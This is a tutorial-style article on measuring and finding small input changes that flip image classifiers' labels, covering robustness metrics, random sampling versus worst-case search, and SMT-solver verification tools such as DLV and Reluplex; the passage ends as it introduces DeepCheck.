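# Finding small input changes that flip a classifier's answer with constraint solvers and statistical tests

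## What it means for a small change to flip a classifier's answer

A program that detects people in video can find a pedestrian in one frame and miss the same pedestrian in another that looks identical. Ramanathan, Pullum and colleagues (2016), in *Integrating Symbolic And Statistical Methods For Testing Intelligent Systems*, produced such frames for a human detector built with OpenCV, an open-source computer-vision library. They combined a constraint solver, which analyzes many inputs at once, with a statistical test, which determines how much sampling is enough. They also tried this approach on code for k-means, which groups data points.

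How distorted a picture looks has surprisingly little to do with whether the detector fails. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing using CNN Features for Synthesis of Adversarial Counterexamples* (Raj, Jha and colleagues, 2017) reports that OpenCV's detector still found people in pictures with strong, visible distortions but missed people in pictures that look almost the same as the originals.

The problem is older than today's neural networks. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace it to 2004, when researchers edited spam e-mails to get them past simple filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the usual name for such inputs, "adversarial examples", in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

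### Scores, labels and the decision boundary

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, using internal numbers, called weights, that come from data rather than from a programmer. A person detector, for example, reduces a picture to a long list of measurements, which its classifier uses to label the picture "person" or "no person".

Most classifiers compute a score for every label before choosing one. In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), a network F turns an input x into scores F(x)₁, …, F(x)ₘ, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The label is the one with the highest score: C(x) = argmaxᵢ F(x)ᵢ. Even a label with a high score can be wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that several kinds of model misclassify slightly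 altered inputs with high confidence.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie. Scores usually vary gradually with the input, but the label changes abruptly at the boundary. A small change to an input near the boundary can therefore flip its label.

A perturbation is a change to an input, and a flip is a resulting change of label. The perturbation may come from an attacker or a search program, but it can also be an ordinary edit. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, and found them generally non-robust.

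The neighbourhood of an input is everything within a chosen distance of it, called the radius. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, use this idea to define local robustness. A model h is robust at x, for radius δ, if h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ, so h is not robust at x if even one input in the neighbourhood gets a different answer.

Some authors compare the new label with the true one instead. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) define an adversarial example as an altered input that the model gets wrong. The two definitions cover the same altered inputs if the model classifies the original input correctly and the alteration doesn't change the true label.

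### Three distances

"Small" needs a number, and for images researchers mostly take it from one of three distances. Consider a picture of four grey pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white:

x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80)

Change A brightens the second pixel by 0.03 and darkens the third by 0.04, which gives (0.20, 0.53, 0.46, 0.80). Change B darkens the first and third pixels by 0.01 and brightens the second and fourth by the same amount, which gives (0.19, 0.51, 0.49, 0.81).

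| Distance | What it measures | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of pixels that differ | 2 | 4 |
| L2 | Square root of the summed squared differences | √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 | √(4 × 0.01²) = 0.02 |
| L-infinity | Largest difference at any one pixel | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Change A is smaller by L0 but larger by the other two distances. So a claim that a classifier withstands small changes means little unless it includes the distance used to measure them. Scionis and colleagues warn that a model resistant to faint changes across the whole picture may be much weaker against changes to a few pixels.

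Now suppose a very simple classifier computes the "person" score minus the "no person" score as

m(x) = x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄ + 0.65

and answers "person" whenever m is above zero. The original picture gives m = 0.05, so the answer is "person". Change A brings m down to −0.09 and change B brings it to −0.01. Both flip the label.

Change B flips the answer with tiny steps because all four push m the same way, by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. Of the sixteen ways to move each of the four pixels up or down by 0.01, only B flips the answer. In a picture with thousands of pixels, aligned pushes can add up to a large change, while a random mix of ups and downs mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this kind of linear behaviour is the main reason neural networks are vulnerable. It may also partly explain why a detector can work under heavy distortion but fail on a faint, well-chosen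 change.

Images usually store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the range, or about 0.004. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a large image classifier, give wrong answers by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is too small a change for anyone to see.

These distances only approximate human perception, and Carlini and Wagner say that none of them is a perfect measure of it. The word "indistinguishable" is also somewhat imprecise. Google DeepMind (2024) showed volunteers pairs of pictures with changes of at most 2 levels, enough to make a network answer "truck" or "cat", and asked which picture looked more cat-like. Changes this faint can slightly sway people's choices, even when people have no confidence that they see anything. It is therefore safer to take "looks identical" to mean that a person would still give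 both pictures the same label without hesitation.

### Testing without the right answer

To call a program's output wrong, a tester needs something to compare it with. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call any procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle. For a program that squares a number, the oracle is one line of arithmetic. An oracle for a person detector would itself have to find people in pictures, so anyone who had one could use it instead of the detector. This difficulty is called the oracle problem. People can label pictures by hand, but a search may try tens of thousands of altered copies of a single frame, which is too many to label.

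When testers don't know the correct output, they can check how outputs relate to each other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a program that computes sin(x). A tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that sin(x) and sin(π − x) must be equal, so a difference between the two outputs exposes a bug. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. The relation that matters for classifiers is that two nearly identical inputs should get the same label.

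This rule is weaker than correctness. A detector that answers "no person" to every picture passes it, and so does a classifier that gives an input and all of its neighbours the same wrong answer. Barr and colleagues would count the rule as a partial oracle, one that can settle only some questions about a program.

The same-answer rule can also raise false alarms. If a person is walking out of the frame, the right answer changes at some point, and two very similar frames on either side of that point should get different labels. A perturbation may also destroy the detail that the answer depends on. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, reports how often common image changes fooled each model, both before and after checking that the correct label had survived the change. With the check, one model's rate fell from 33.1% to 20.9% on a set of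 200 items, and from 87.0% to 21.7% on a set of only 30. The rule depends on the assumption that the change is harmless, which is easiest to defend when the radius is very small and the original picture is a clear case.

### A solver, a test and a gradient

With the rule defined, the remaining task is to find a pair of inputs that breaks it or gain some assurance that no such pair exists. Most of this work uses three tools.

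A constraint solver takes a list of conditions and looks for values that meet all of them. For the four-pixel picture, the conditions might be that no pixel moves by more than 0.01, that every brightness stays between 0 and 1, and that m ends up below zero. The solver can then return change B. If the tester lowers the limit to 0.008, m can fall by at most 0.008 × 6 = 0.048, which is less than the 0.05 needed, so the solver reports that no solution exists. This proves that no picture in the neighbourhood has m below zero. With a real classifier, the solver may also run out of time, in which case the tester doesn't learn whether a solution exists.

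In a hypothesis test, the tester samples altered copies at random, counts how many flip the label, and infers how common flips are, with a limit on the risk of being wrong. Suppose the tester picks at random from the sixteen up-or-down patterns, of which one flips the label. Fifty draws would miss that pattern only about 4% of the time. A tester who sees no flips in fifty draws therefore has decent grounds to say that flips are rarer than one in sixteen, but no grounds to say that there are none.

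A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, and each slope gives the rate at which the score changes as that number increases. In the toy classifier, the slopes of m are (1, −2, 2, −1). Change B lowers m by moving each pixel against the sign of its slope, so finding it requires no search. In a neural network, the slopes vary with the input, so a gradient step is only a well-informed guess.

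The guess can be very good, though. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a single gradient step flips the label with probability at least 0.95 in convolutional networks, a standard design for images, when the weights are random and the network's shape meets fairly mild assumptions. For typical inputs, the step has a length of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the L2 length of the input and d is how many numbers it contains. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so the change is on the order of one four-hundredth of the picture's length, up to a constant that depends on the network. The theorem covers untrained networks, so it does not show how any particular detector in use behaves.

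When a gradient search finds no small change that flips the classifier's answer, the classifier may be strong or the search may be weak, as Scionis and colleagues point out.

### What the tester can see

A tester's access to the model determines which of these tools they can use. Serban and colleagues separate the white-box case, in which the tester knows the model and its weights completely, from the black-box case, in which the tester can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Some black-box systems return a score for every label, while others return only the final label. Some also limit the number of queries.

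A solver needs the classifier's formula, or some usable description of it, to turn into conditions. Computing a gradient normally requires the weights as well, but a tester who sees scores can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one input number at a time. This takes five queries for the four-pixel picture and 150,529 for the colour picture above. The hypothesis test needs the least information, only whether the label changed.

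Keeping a classifier's weights secret protects it less than it may seem. Carlini and Wagner note that an attacker with black-box access can train a substitute model on the target's answers, attack the substitute with full knowledge of its weights, and use the resulting examples against the target.

### Why cross-validation says little about one neighbourhood

Developers usually test their classifiers with cross-validation or bootstrapping, according to Ramanathan and colleagues. In cross-validation, the developer holds back part of the labelled data, fits the classifier to the rest, and counts the correct answers on the held-back part, usually repeating this with a different part each time. Bootstrapping is similar but uses random resamples of the data. Both methods estimate the probability that h(x) is correct when x comes from the same source as the training data.

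That number is useful, but it is an average over separate inputs, not over all the inputs in one neighbourhood. If each of 784 grey pixels can move by up to 8 levels in either direction, the neighbourhood of one small picture contains 17⁷⁸⁴ pictures, a number with more than 960 digits. A held-back data set will typically contain only one of them, the original.

Szegedy and colleagues tested a network for reading handwritten digits that got only 1.54% of the test images wrong. Changes chosen to fool it, averaging 0.065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, cut its accuracy on the training images to 0%. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, about one and a half times as strong, caused no errors on the same images, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3%. So adding noise to the test data would have given little hint of the problem. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in "pockets"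 that random sampling around an input rarely hits.

Much the same holds for current video models. In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that name the human action in a clip. They used 100 videos and, for attacks with access to the weights, limited the change to any value to 8/255. UniFormerV2, the most accurate model on unaltered clips, was right 86.7% of the time before the attacks and 27.0% after them, averaged over the attack methods. TSM, an older model, fell from 63.1% to 28.5%, which erased UniFormerV2's lead of more than 20 points.

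## How sensitivity is measured

A tester can measure a classifier's sensitivity near a given input by the distance to the nearest input that flips the answer, by how often a random change flips it, or by how fast the classifier's scores change as the input changes. For a large image, a classifier can look nearly perfect by one of these measures and very poor by another.

### Measures for a single input

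The smallest flip distance of an input x is the size of the smallest perturbation δ that changes its label:

r(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) }

C(x) is the label, and "inf" means the minimum, or the limit that the sizes approach if there is no minimum. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) measures size by L-infinity and calls the result pointwise robustness. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) uses L2. Both are worst-case measures, because no perturbation smaller than r(x) flips the label. Finding the exact r(x) of a neural network is very hard, and a constraint solver is one way to attempt it.

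For the flip probability, the tester first has to choose a distribution ω from which to draw perturbations:

p(x, ω) = Pr[ C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) ], with δ drawn from ω

The flip probability p at a given radius is the probability that a perturbation δ, drawn uniformly from the neighbourhood of that radius, changes the classifier's label. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines a flip using the classifier's scores, counting one whenever another label scores at least as high as the original. Many researchers instead report 1 − p, which they call "probabilistic robustness". *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for this quantity, interprets it as the long-run share of independently drawn perturbations that preserve the label.

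The ratio of output change to input change compares two inputs directly:

K(x, x′) = ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

One measure of sensitivity is the change in a classifier's scores, taken before it picks a label, divided by the change in its input. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that this ratio never exceeds. A small ratio means that the scores change slowly, but it doesn't determine whether the label changes. For example, if a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a single score, multiplying that score by ten makes every ratio ten times larger without changing any labels.

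### The linear case

All of these are easy to work out when the score is linear, m(x) = w·x + b, and the label depends on its sign. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, which is at most ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖ and reaches that size only when δ points along w or directly against it. To bring the score to zero, the perturbation therefore needs a length of at least

r(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

The four-pixel classifier from the previous section has w = (1, −2, 2, −1) and b = 0.65, and its score for the original picture is 0.05. The length of w is √10, or about 3.16, so the L2 distance from the original picture to the boundary is 0.05 / 3.16 ≈ 0.0158. The nearest picture on the boundary is (0.195, 0.51, 0.49, 0.805). Change B has a length of 0.02, which is slightly more than this minimum distance.

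For L-infinity, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 6, so the distance is 0.0083, which is between the solver's limits of 0.008 and 0.01. The L0 distance is 1, because brightening the second pixel alone by 0.025 is enough to flip the answer.

How often a step in a random direction flips the picture's label depends on the step's length. Steps shorter than 0.0158 never flip it, steps of 0.02 flip it about 5.6% of the time, and steps of 0.1 flip it about 40% of the time. The probability stays below 50% at any length because at least half of all directions lead away from the boundary or run alongside it.

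The ratio is 0.14 / 0.05 = 2.8 for change A and 0.06 / 0.02 = 3.0 for change B. It can't exceed 3.16, the length of w. More generally, if a two-label classifier has score m(x) and the ratio never exceeds K, the smallest flip distance is at least |m(x)| / K. A tester who knows both the score and K can therefore guarantee that no change smaller than this flips the answer.

### From one input to a whole data set

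A developer usually wants to compare classifiers, not single pictures. Bastani and colleagues choose a radius ε, beyond which flips no longer matter, and define two statistics over inputs x from the data:

- Adversarial frequency: φ(ε) = Pr[ r(x) ≤ ε ]
- Adversarial severity: μ(ε) = E[ r(x) | r(x) ≤ ε ]

The frequency is the share of inputs that have a flip within the radius. The severity is the average distance from those inputs to their nearest flip, so a lower severity is worse.

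Suppose the radius is 20 brightness levels and one classifier has flip distances of 2, 4, 30, 40 and 50 on five inputs. Its frequency is 40% and its severity is 3. A second classifier, with distances of 17, 18, 19, 19 and 40, has a frequency of 80% and a severity of about 18. The second classifier fails on more inputs, but only under changes close to the limit. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important in most cases and use severity to separate classifiers with similar frequencies.

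LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, labelled 99.08% of the test images correctly. A search within a radius of 20 levels out of 255 found a flip for 7.15% of the images (the adversarial frequency), at an average distance of 12.4 levels (the severity). Network-in-Network, a 23-layer model for small colour photographs, had a test accuracy of 91.31%. At the same radius, its adversarial frequency was 61.5% and its severity was 2.82 levels.

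These figures depend on the search as well as the network. A search that misses the nearest flip overestimates r(x) and so underestimates the frequency. With an older search method from Szegedy and colleagues, LeNet's measured frequency was only 1.32%.

The gap matters when a developer tries to fix the problem. Bastani and colleagues retrained LeNet for two rounds on adversarial examples from the older search. The frequency measured by that search fell by a quarter, from 1.32% to 0.99%, but the frequency measured by their own search barely changed, from 7.15% to 6.97%. Retraining had mostly made the network resistant to the older search. Retraining on examples from their own search instead reduced the 7.15% to 5.03%. The severity also fell, from 12.4 to 11.7 levels, but this does not necessarily mean that any input became more fragile. If retraining removes the flips near the edge of the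 radius, the average distance of the remaining ones falls.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, build their data-level measure on the ratio instead. They also call it probabilistic robustness, but it is not the 1 − p described above. A network f has their property if

Pr[ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖ given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ] ≥ 1 − ε

where x and x′ both come from the distribution of real inputs, δ is now a radius, and ε is a tolerated failure rate. In words, when two real inputs are close, their outputs must nearly always be close too. The choice of distribution is the main point. A strange picture that no camera would produce has almost no weight here, while a single such picture is enough to ruin a worst-case score.

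The definition limits the scores but not the label, so the four-pixel classifier satisfies it perfectly with k = 4, even though its label flips at a distance of 0.0158. The definition also conditions on two inputs lying within a tiny radius of each other, which almost never happens when two photographs are picked independently. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown, which makes the probability easier to compute but weakens its connection to real inputs.

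### Why a close flip can escape random sampling

In four dimensions, the flip distance and the flip probability give roughly the same warning. In a real picture they can come apart completely.

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at L2 distance r, and a tester takes steps of length R in random directions. A step crosses the boundary only if the part of it that points towards the boundary is longer than r. With d numbers in the input, a random step spreads its length over d directions, so the part pointing any one way is typically only about R/√d. It follows a nearly normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation R/√d, which gives

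p ≈ Φ(−r√d / R)

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. Drawing from the whole neighbourhood of radius R gives almost the same answer, because in so many dimensions nearly all of the volume lies just under the surface.

For the 224 by 224 colour picture, d = 150,528 and √d is about 388. Only the ratio of r to R matters, so r can serve as the unit of length:

| Length of random step (r = 1) | Flip probability |
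|---|---|
| 50 | about 4 in 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | about 5 in 100,000 |
| 200 | about 2.6% |
| 500 | about 22% |

At a step length of 50, a tester trying a million random pictures per second would wait more than seven years, on average, for the first flip, even though a flip exists at a step length of 1.

Mathematicians have proved versions of this for broad classes of classifier. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) showed that a linear classifier withstands random noise about √d times as large as the smallest change that flips its answer. For this picture and a flip rate of 1%, their lower bound on the factor is 119, and the normal approximation gives 167. Fawzi and colleagues extended the √d result to boundaries with small curvature.

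They also studied a mixed case, in which a search picks m directions at random and then looks for the smallest perturbation that combines them and flips the answer. The distance needed is about r√(d/m). When m is 1% of d, this is 10 times the smallest flip distance, while a single random direction needs several hundred times that distance. A mostly random search can therefore still find small flips if it has some freedom to optimize.

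In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) reverse the calculation, working out the distance to the boundary from the error rate. If random noise with standard deviation σ in each value causes errors at a rate μ, a flat boundary must lie at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the distance is about 0.23. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, the typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

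They compared this prediction with the nearest errors that a gradient-based search could find for several image networks. For most test images, the distance to the nearest error found was close to the prediction. This suggests that adversarial examples need no special explanation, because a network that errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image should also have errors very near the original. The match was weakest for a network trained to resist attacks, whose errors were further away than predicted.

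The flat-boundary formula can overestimate the smallest change that flips the answer, as a picture of a panda shows. Noise with a typical length of 31.4 made a network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246. This was a good estimate for that label, since a search aimed at it found an error at 0.189. But a search that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the estimate.

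The shape of the boundary can even reverse which of two pictures ranks as safer. Suppose the first picture is at distance 1 from a flat boundary, and the second is at the center of a sphere of radius 3, with a different label everywhere outside. The second is three times safer by smallest flip distance, but random steps of length 50 flip its label every time and practically never flip the first picture's label.

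Something like that sphere seems to surround many adversarial examples. Raj (2020), in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence Systems*, took 1,000 pictures that DeepFool, a gradient-based attack, had altered to fool an image network called CaffeNet. Raj then sampled random pictures at a fixed distance from each one and checked whether their most common label was the correct one. The correct label was the most common for 5.7% of the altered pictures at a distance of 50, 58.3% at 200 and 92.6% at 500. By 5,000 the share had fallen back to 64.1%, as the samples spread over more labels. The regions with the wrong label must curve, so that a long enough step in most directions leaves them, because with a single flat boundary more than half of the samples would always stay on the wrong side. The flat-boundary formula is therefore unreliable near an adversarial example, though it works fairly well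 near many ordinary pictures.

### Sampling the features that matter

If most random changes fall on pixels that hardly affect the classifier's answer, a tester can concentrate on the pixels that affect it more. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) bases a confidence score on this idea. Sumit Kumar Jha also worked on the 2016 study of the OpenCV detector.

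The method starts from attributions, numbers that divide the credit for a classifier's score among the input's features. One way to compute the attribution Aⱼ of feature j is to change the input gradually from a baseline, such as an all-black picture, to the actual picture, average the slope of the score with respect to feature j along the way, and multiply that average by the feature's total change. These attributions add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's score.

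The tester then selects features with probability

P(j) = |Aⱼ/xⱼ| / Σₖ |Aₖ/xₖ|

and resets each selected feature to its baseline value. The attribution-based confidence score is the share of these altered copies that keep the original label. Jha and colleagues divide by xⱼ because Aⱼ/xⱼ approximates how sensitive the score is to feature j.

For the four-pixel classifier with a black baseline, Aⱼ/xⱼ equals the weight wⱼ. The tester selects the four pixels with probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. If each copy has one blackened pixel, the label flips only when that pixel is the first or third. The confidence score is therefore 1/2, which correctly indicates that the answer is unstable.

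This score is one minus the probability of a flip under a distribution that favours changes to influential features. It doesn't limit changes to a radius, and resetting a bright pixel to black is a large change in L2 or L-infinity distance. A high score means that the answer survives the loss of important features, but a small change could still flip it. Computing the attributions this way also requires gradients.

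The experiments tested whether the score drops when a network shouldn't be trusted. Raj reports that, for a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard dataset, about 70% of MNIST images scored above 0.85. Some images from FashionMNIST, which shows clothing, and notMNIST, which shows letters, also scored above 0.85 (19% and 26%, respectively), even though the network had no correct answer to give for them. As the digits were rotated further from upright, the score and the network's accuracy fell together. The score was also low for adversarial examples.

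The score helps distinguish digits from clothing, but it would be a crude filter. A cut-off at 0.85 would reject about 30% of ordinary digits and still let through about 20% of the clothing. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that small input changes can alter attributions, so an attacker might target the score itself. They argue that fooling both the classifier and its confidence score is harder than fooling the classifier alone.

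### Attackers, noise and newer definitions

The smallest flip distance and Bastani and colleagues' adversarial frequency, which depends on it, are suitable measures when the threat is a skilled attacker. Such an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random, so a classifier isn't protected just because flips are rare.

The flip probability is a good measure for sensor noise, vibration and other changes that nobody chooses. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso argue that a network that fails only on very unlikely inputs may reasonably count as robust, and that random training methods are unlikely to produce one that never fails. How low the probability must be depends on how the network is used. At 5 flips per 100,000 noisy pictures, a camera that records 30 frames per second would produce about five flips an hour,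 if the noise is independent from frame to frame. At the same flip rate, an attacker who tried 100,000 random changes would succeed about 99% of the time.

The weak point of the flip probability is the distribution, which testers rarely know. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, replace the single distribution ω with a whole set P of allowed ones, and take the worst:

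min over ω in P of [ 1 − p(x, ω) ]

An answer counts as preserved if it matches the true label. If P, the set of perturbation distributions, contains every possible distribution, including those that always produce the same perturbation, the measure becomes the worst-case one. If P contains only one distribution, the measure becomes ordinary probabilistic robustness. Choices of P between these extremes cover random noise whose exact distribution is unknown.

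In practice they trained a small network to produce harmful noise from a mixture of bell curves. For ResNet18, a common image network, on small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set, the share of correct answers that survived was as follows:

| Largest change to any value | Uniform noise | Learned noise | Gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.71% | 96.77% | 34.91% |
| 8/255 | 99.30% | 90.98% | 6.33% |
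| 16/255 | 97.26% | 76.27% | 0.05% |

The same network at the same radius can thus score 97% or almost zero, depending on how the perturbation is chosen. Wang and colleagues present the learned-noise figure as a cautious estimate for a tester who doesn't know the noise. It is more cautious than the uniform figure, but it isn't a guaranteed minimum. Letting the noise depend on the picture cannot raise the true minimum, yet at 16/255 the estimate rose from 73.25% to 84.17% when they allowed this, so the search evidently didn't find the worst noise.

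Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that probabilistic claims involve too many settings. A typical claim states, with a given level of confidence, that most inputs have a flip probability below some tolerance. Raising the tolerance or lowering the confidence level improves the result. Their alternative, tower robustness, is a single probability, the chance that the classifier correctly labels a randomly drawn neighbour of an input drawn from the data. The name comes from the tower law, the rule that an average of averages equals the overall average.

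One study derived upper and lower bounds on a measure of robustness to random noise and compared six training methods. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, a method that trains on random perturbations had the highest lower bound, above 90.6%. Training against a gradient-based attack came second, at slightly above 80%. That order makes sense for random noise, but it does not show which methods best resist attackers.

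Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, study networks that output a number, for which a flip has no obvious meaning. For a given amount of input noise, they estimate a level that the network's mean squared error will stay below with high probability. Their method treats the network as a black box, and they use "robustness curves" to compare results within and between data sets.

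Averages like tower robustness are easy to compare but don't show where the failures are. A classifier that mislabels one neighbour in ten around every input has a tower robustness of 90%. So does one that is always right around nine inputs out of ten and always wrong around the tenth. In a person detector, the second pattern could mean missing the same pedestrian in frame after frame.

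## Searching with a constraint solver

Unlike random sampling, a constraint solver covers the whole neighbourhood of an input, provided the tester can describe the classifier as a set of conditions. Most solvers used for this are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which handle formulas that join arithmetic conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

### Turning a classifier into a formula

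Each unit of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The function is often ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Here is a network with one input and two such units:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.3

It gives label A when y is positive and label B otherwise. At x = 0.2, y is 0.1, so the label is A. To look for a flip within radius ε, a tester writes u and v for the outputs of the two units and has the solver look for numbers that meet all of these conditions:

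1. 0.2 − ε ≤ x ≤ 0.2 + ε (the input stays in the neighbourhood)
2. a = 2x − 1
3. either a > 0 and u = a, or a ≤ 0 and u = 0
4. either x > 0 and v = x, or x ≤ 0 and v = 0
5. y = u − v + 0.3
6. y ≤ 0 (the label is not A)

A larger network needs one equation of this kind for every unit in every layer. With more than two labels, the last condition becomes "some other label scores at least as high as the original one". The input bounds are simple when the tester measures the size of the change by L-infinity, because each pixel then has its own range. An L2 limit adds squared terms, which makes the problem harder for many solvers.

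Conditions 3 and 4 are the difficult ones. Each contains an "or", which splits the problem into a case where the unit is on and a case where it is off. Two units give four cases:

| u | v | Range of x | y | Where the label is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ 0 | 0.3 | nowhere |
| off | on | 0 < x ≤ 0.5 | 0.3 − x | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| on | on | x > 0.5 | x − 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| on | off | none | – | – |

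The flipped region therefore runs from 0.3 to 0.7. With ε = 0.05, x can't go above 0.25, so the solver returns no. With ε = 0.15, x can reach 0.35, so the solver returns yes, along with a value between 0.3 and 0.35.

To find the smallest flip distance, the tester keeps halving the interval between the largest radius that gave a "no" and the smallest that gave a "yes". The next radius, 0.1, gives a yes because y is exactly zero at x = 0.3 and label A requires a positive y. Radii of 0.075 and 0.0875 both give a no. After ten queries, the interval is about 0.0001 wide and closing in on 0.1. Distances found this way are exact enough to use for evaluating faster attacks.

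The main obstacle is the number of cases, which doubles with every ReLU unit. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so every practical method avoids checking most of them.

### Layer-by-layer search

One early verifier turned a whole network into constraints and could handle only six neurons. DLV, the program presented in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016), instead works through the network one layer at a time, using the SMT solver Z3.

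DLV replaces the continuous neighbourhood with a grid. It selects some of the numbers in a layer and a step size for each. One move raises or lowers any of these numbers by their step sizes and leaves the rest unchanged. Starting from the original picture, the search applies moves until it leaves the neighbourhood and checks the label after each one.

A grid can miss flips. In the one-input network, a step of 0.6 from x = 0.2 passes over the whole flipped region and lands on 0.8, where the label is also A. Huang and colleagues proved that an exhaustive search finds a flip if there is one, provided the moves are "minimal", meaning that checking the two ends of a move is enough to detect any change of label along it. They concede that computing minimal moves is impractical, but pixel values are whole numbers, so in principle the steps can shrink to a single brightness level.

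If DLV finds no flip in one layer, it continues in the next. It chooses a new region that covers the old one, and smaller steps that can be combined to reproduce the old moves. Z3 helps find suitable sizes for both. When DLV finds a flip in the hidden values, it works backwards to a picture that produces them, and drops the flip if none exists.

A small network that classifies points as above or below a curve shows why the extra layers help. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), all eight grid points one step away had the same label, although the region between them contained both labels. DLV then moved to the first hidden layer, varied two of its 20 units, and found a change that flipped the label.

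For larger networks, Huang and colleagues had to give up some of the guarantee. On a digit classifier with 600,810 parameters, they varied at most 150 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer, choosing those furthest from the layer's average. They also relaxed the rule about retracing moves, because the exact version led to tiny steps and too much computation. A "safe" result then covers only the selected values and the steps tried.

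DLV found flips much more often when it could change more values. On 500 images of digits, a quick version of the search that followed a single path succeeded on 52.3% with 75 values, 79% with 150 and 98% with 450. It took one to two minutes per image on a laptop.

DLV also ran on the same laptop with VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters. DLV made VGG16 label a street sign a "bird house" by changing 6,346 values in the second layer. It found no flip for another sign using 20,000 values, but that is less than 1% of the layer's 3.2 million, so this is weak evidence that the sign is safe.

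### Reluplex and delayed case splits

Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints, and splits a ReLU unit into cases only when other repairs have failed.

On the one-input network with ε = 0.15, Reluplex starts by ignoring the link between each unit's input and output, and requires only that u and v are not negative. The remaining conditions are linear, and one solution is x = 0.2, a = −0.6, u = 0, v = 0.3 and y = 0. Reluplex then checks the units and finds that u is correct, because a is negative, but v should be 0.2. It can repair this by raising x to 0.3, which changes a to −0.4 and leaves u correct. Every condition now holds, so Reluplex has found the flip without splitting any units.

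With ε = 0.05, the same repair would push x above its limit of 0.25. Lowering v to 0.2 instead would make y positive, which breaks the condition for a flip. After a set number of failed repairs to the same unit, Reluplex splits it into two cases. If the unit is on, v equals x and is at most 0.25, but a flip needs v to be at least 0.3. If it is off, x must be zero or less, which is outside the neighbourhood. Neither case works, so there is no flip, and the search never had to split u.

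The main test of Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Huang and colleagues doubted that the method could scale to practical image classifiers, since their own digit network had 630,016 ReLU units.

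### DeepCheck and single activation patterns

A tester can also avoid case splits by fixing every case in advance. This idea comes from symbolic execution, a technique for testing ordinary programs. A symbolic execution tool runs a program with some inputs left as unknowns, records the condition at each "if" it reaches, and passes the conditions to a solver. Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues applied symbolic execution to ReLU networks with their tool DeepCheck in *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*.

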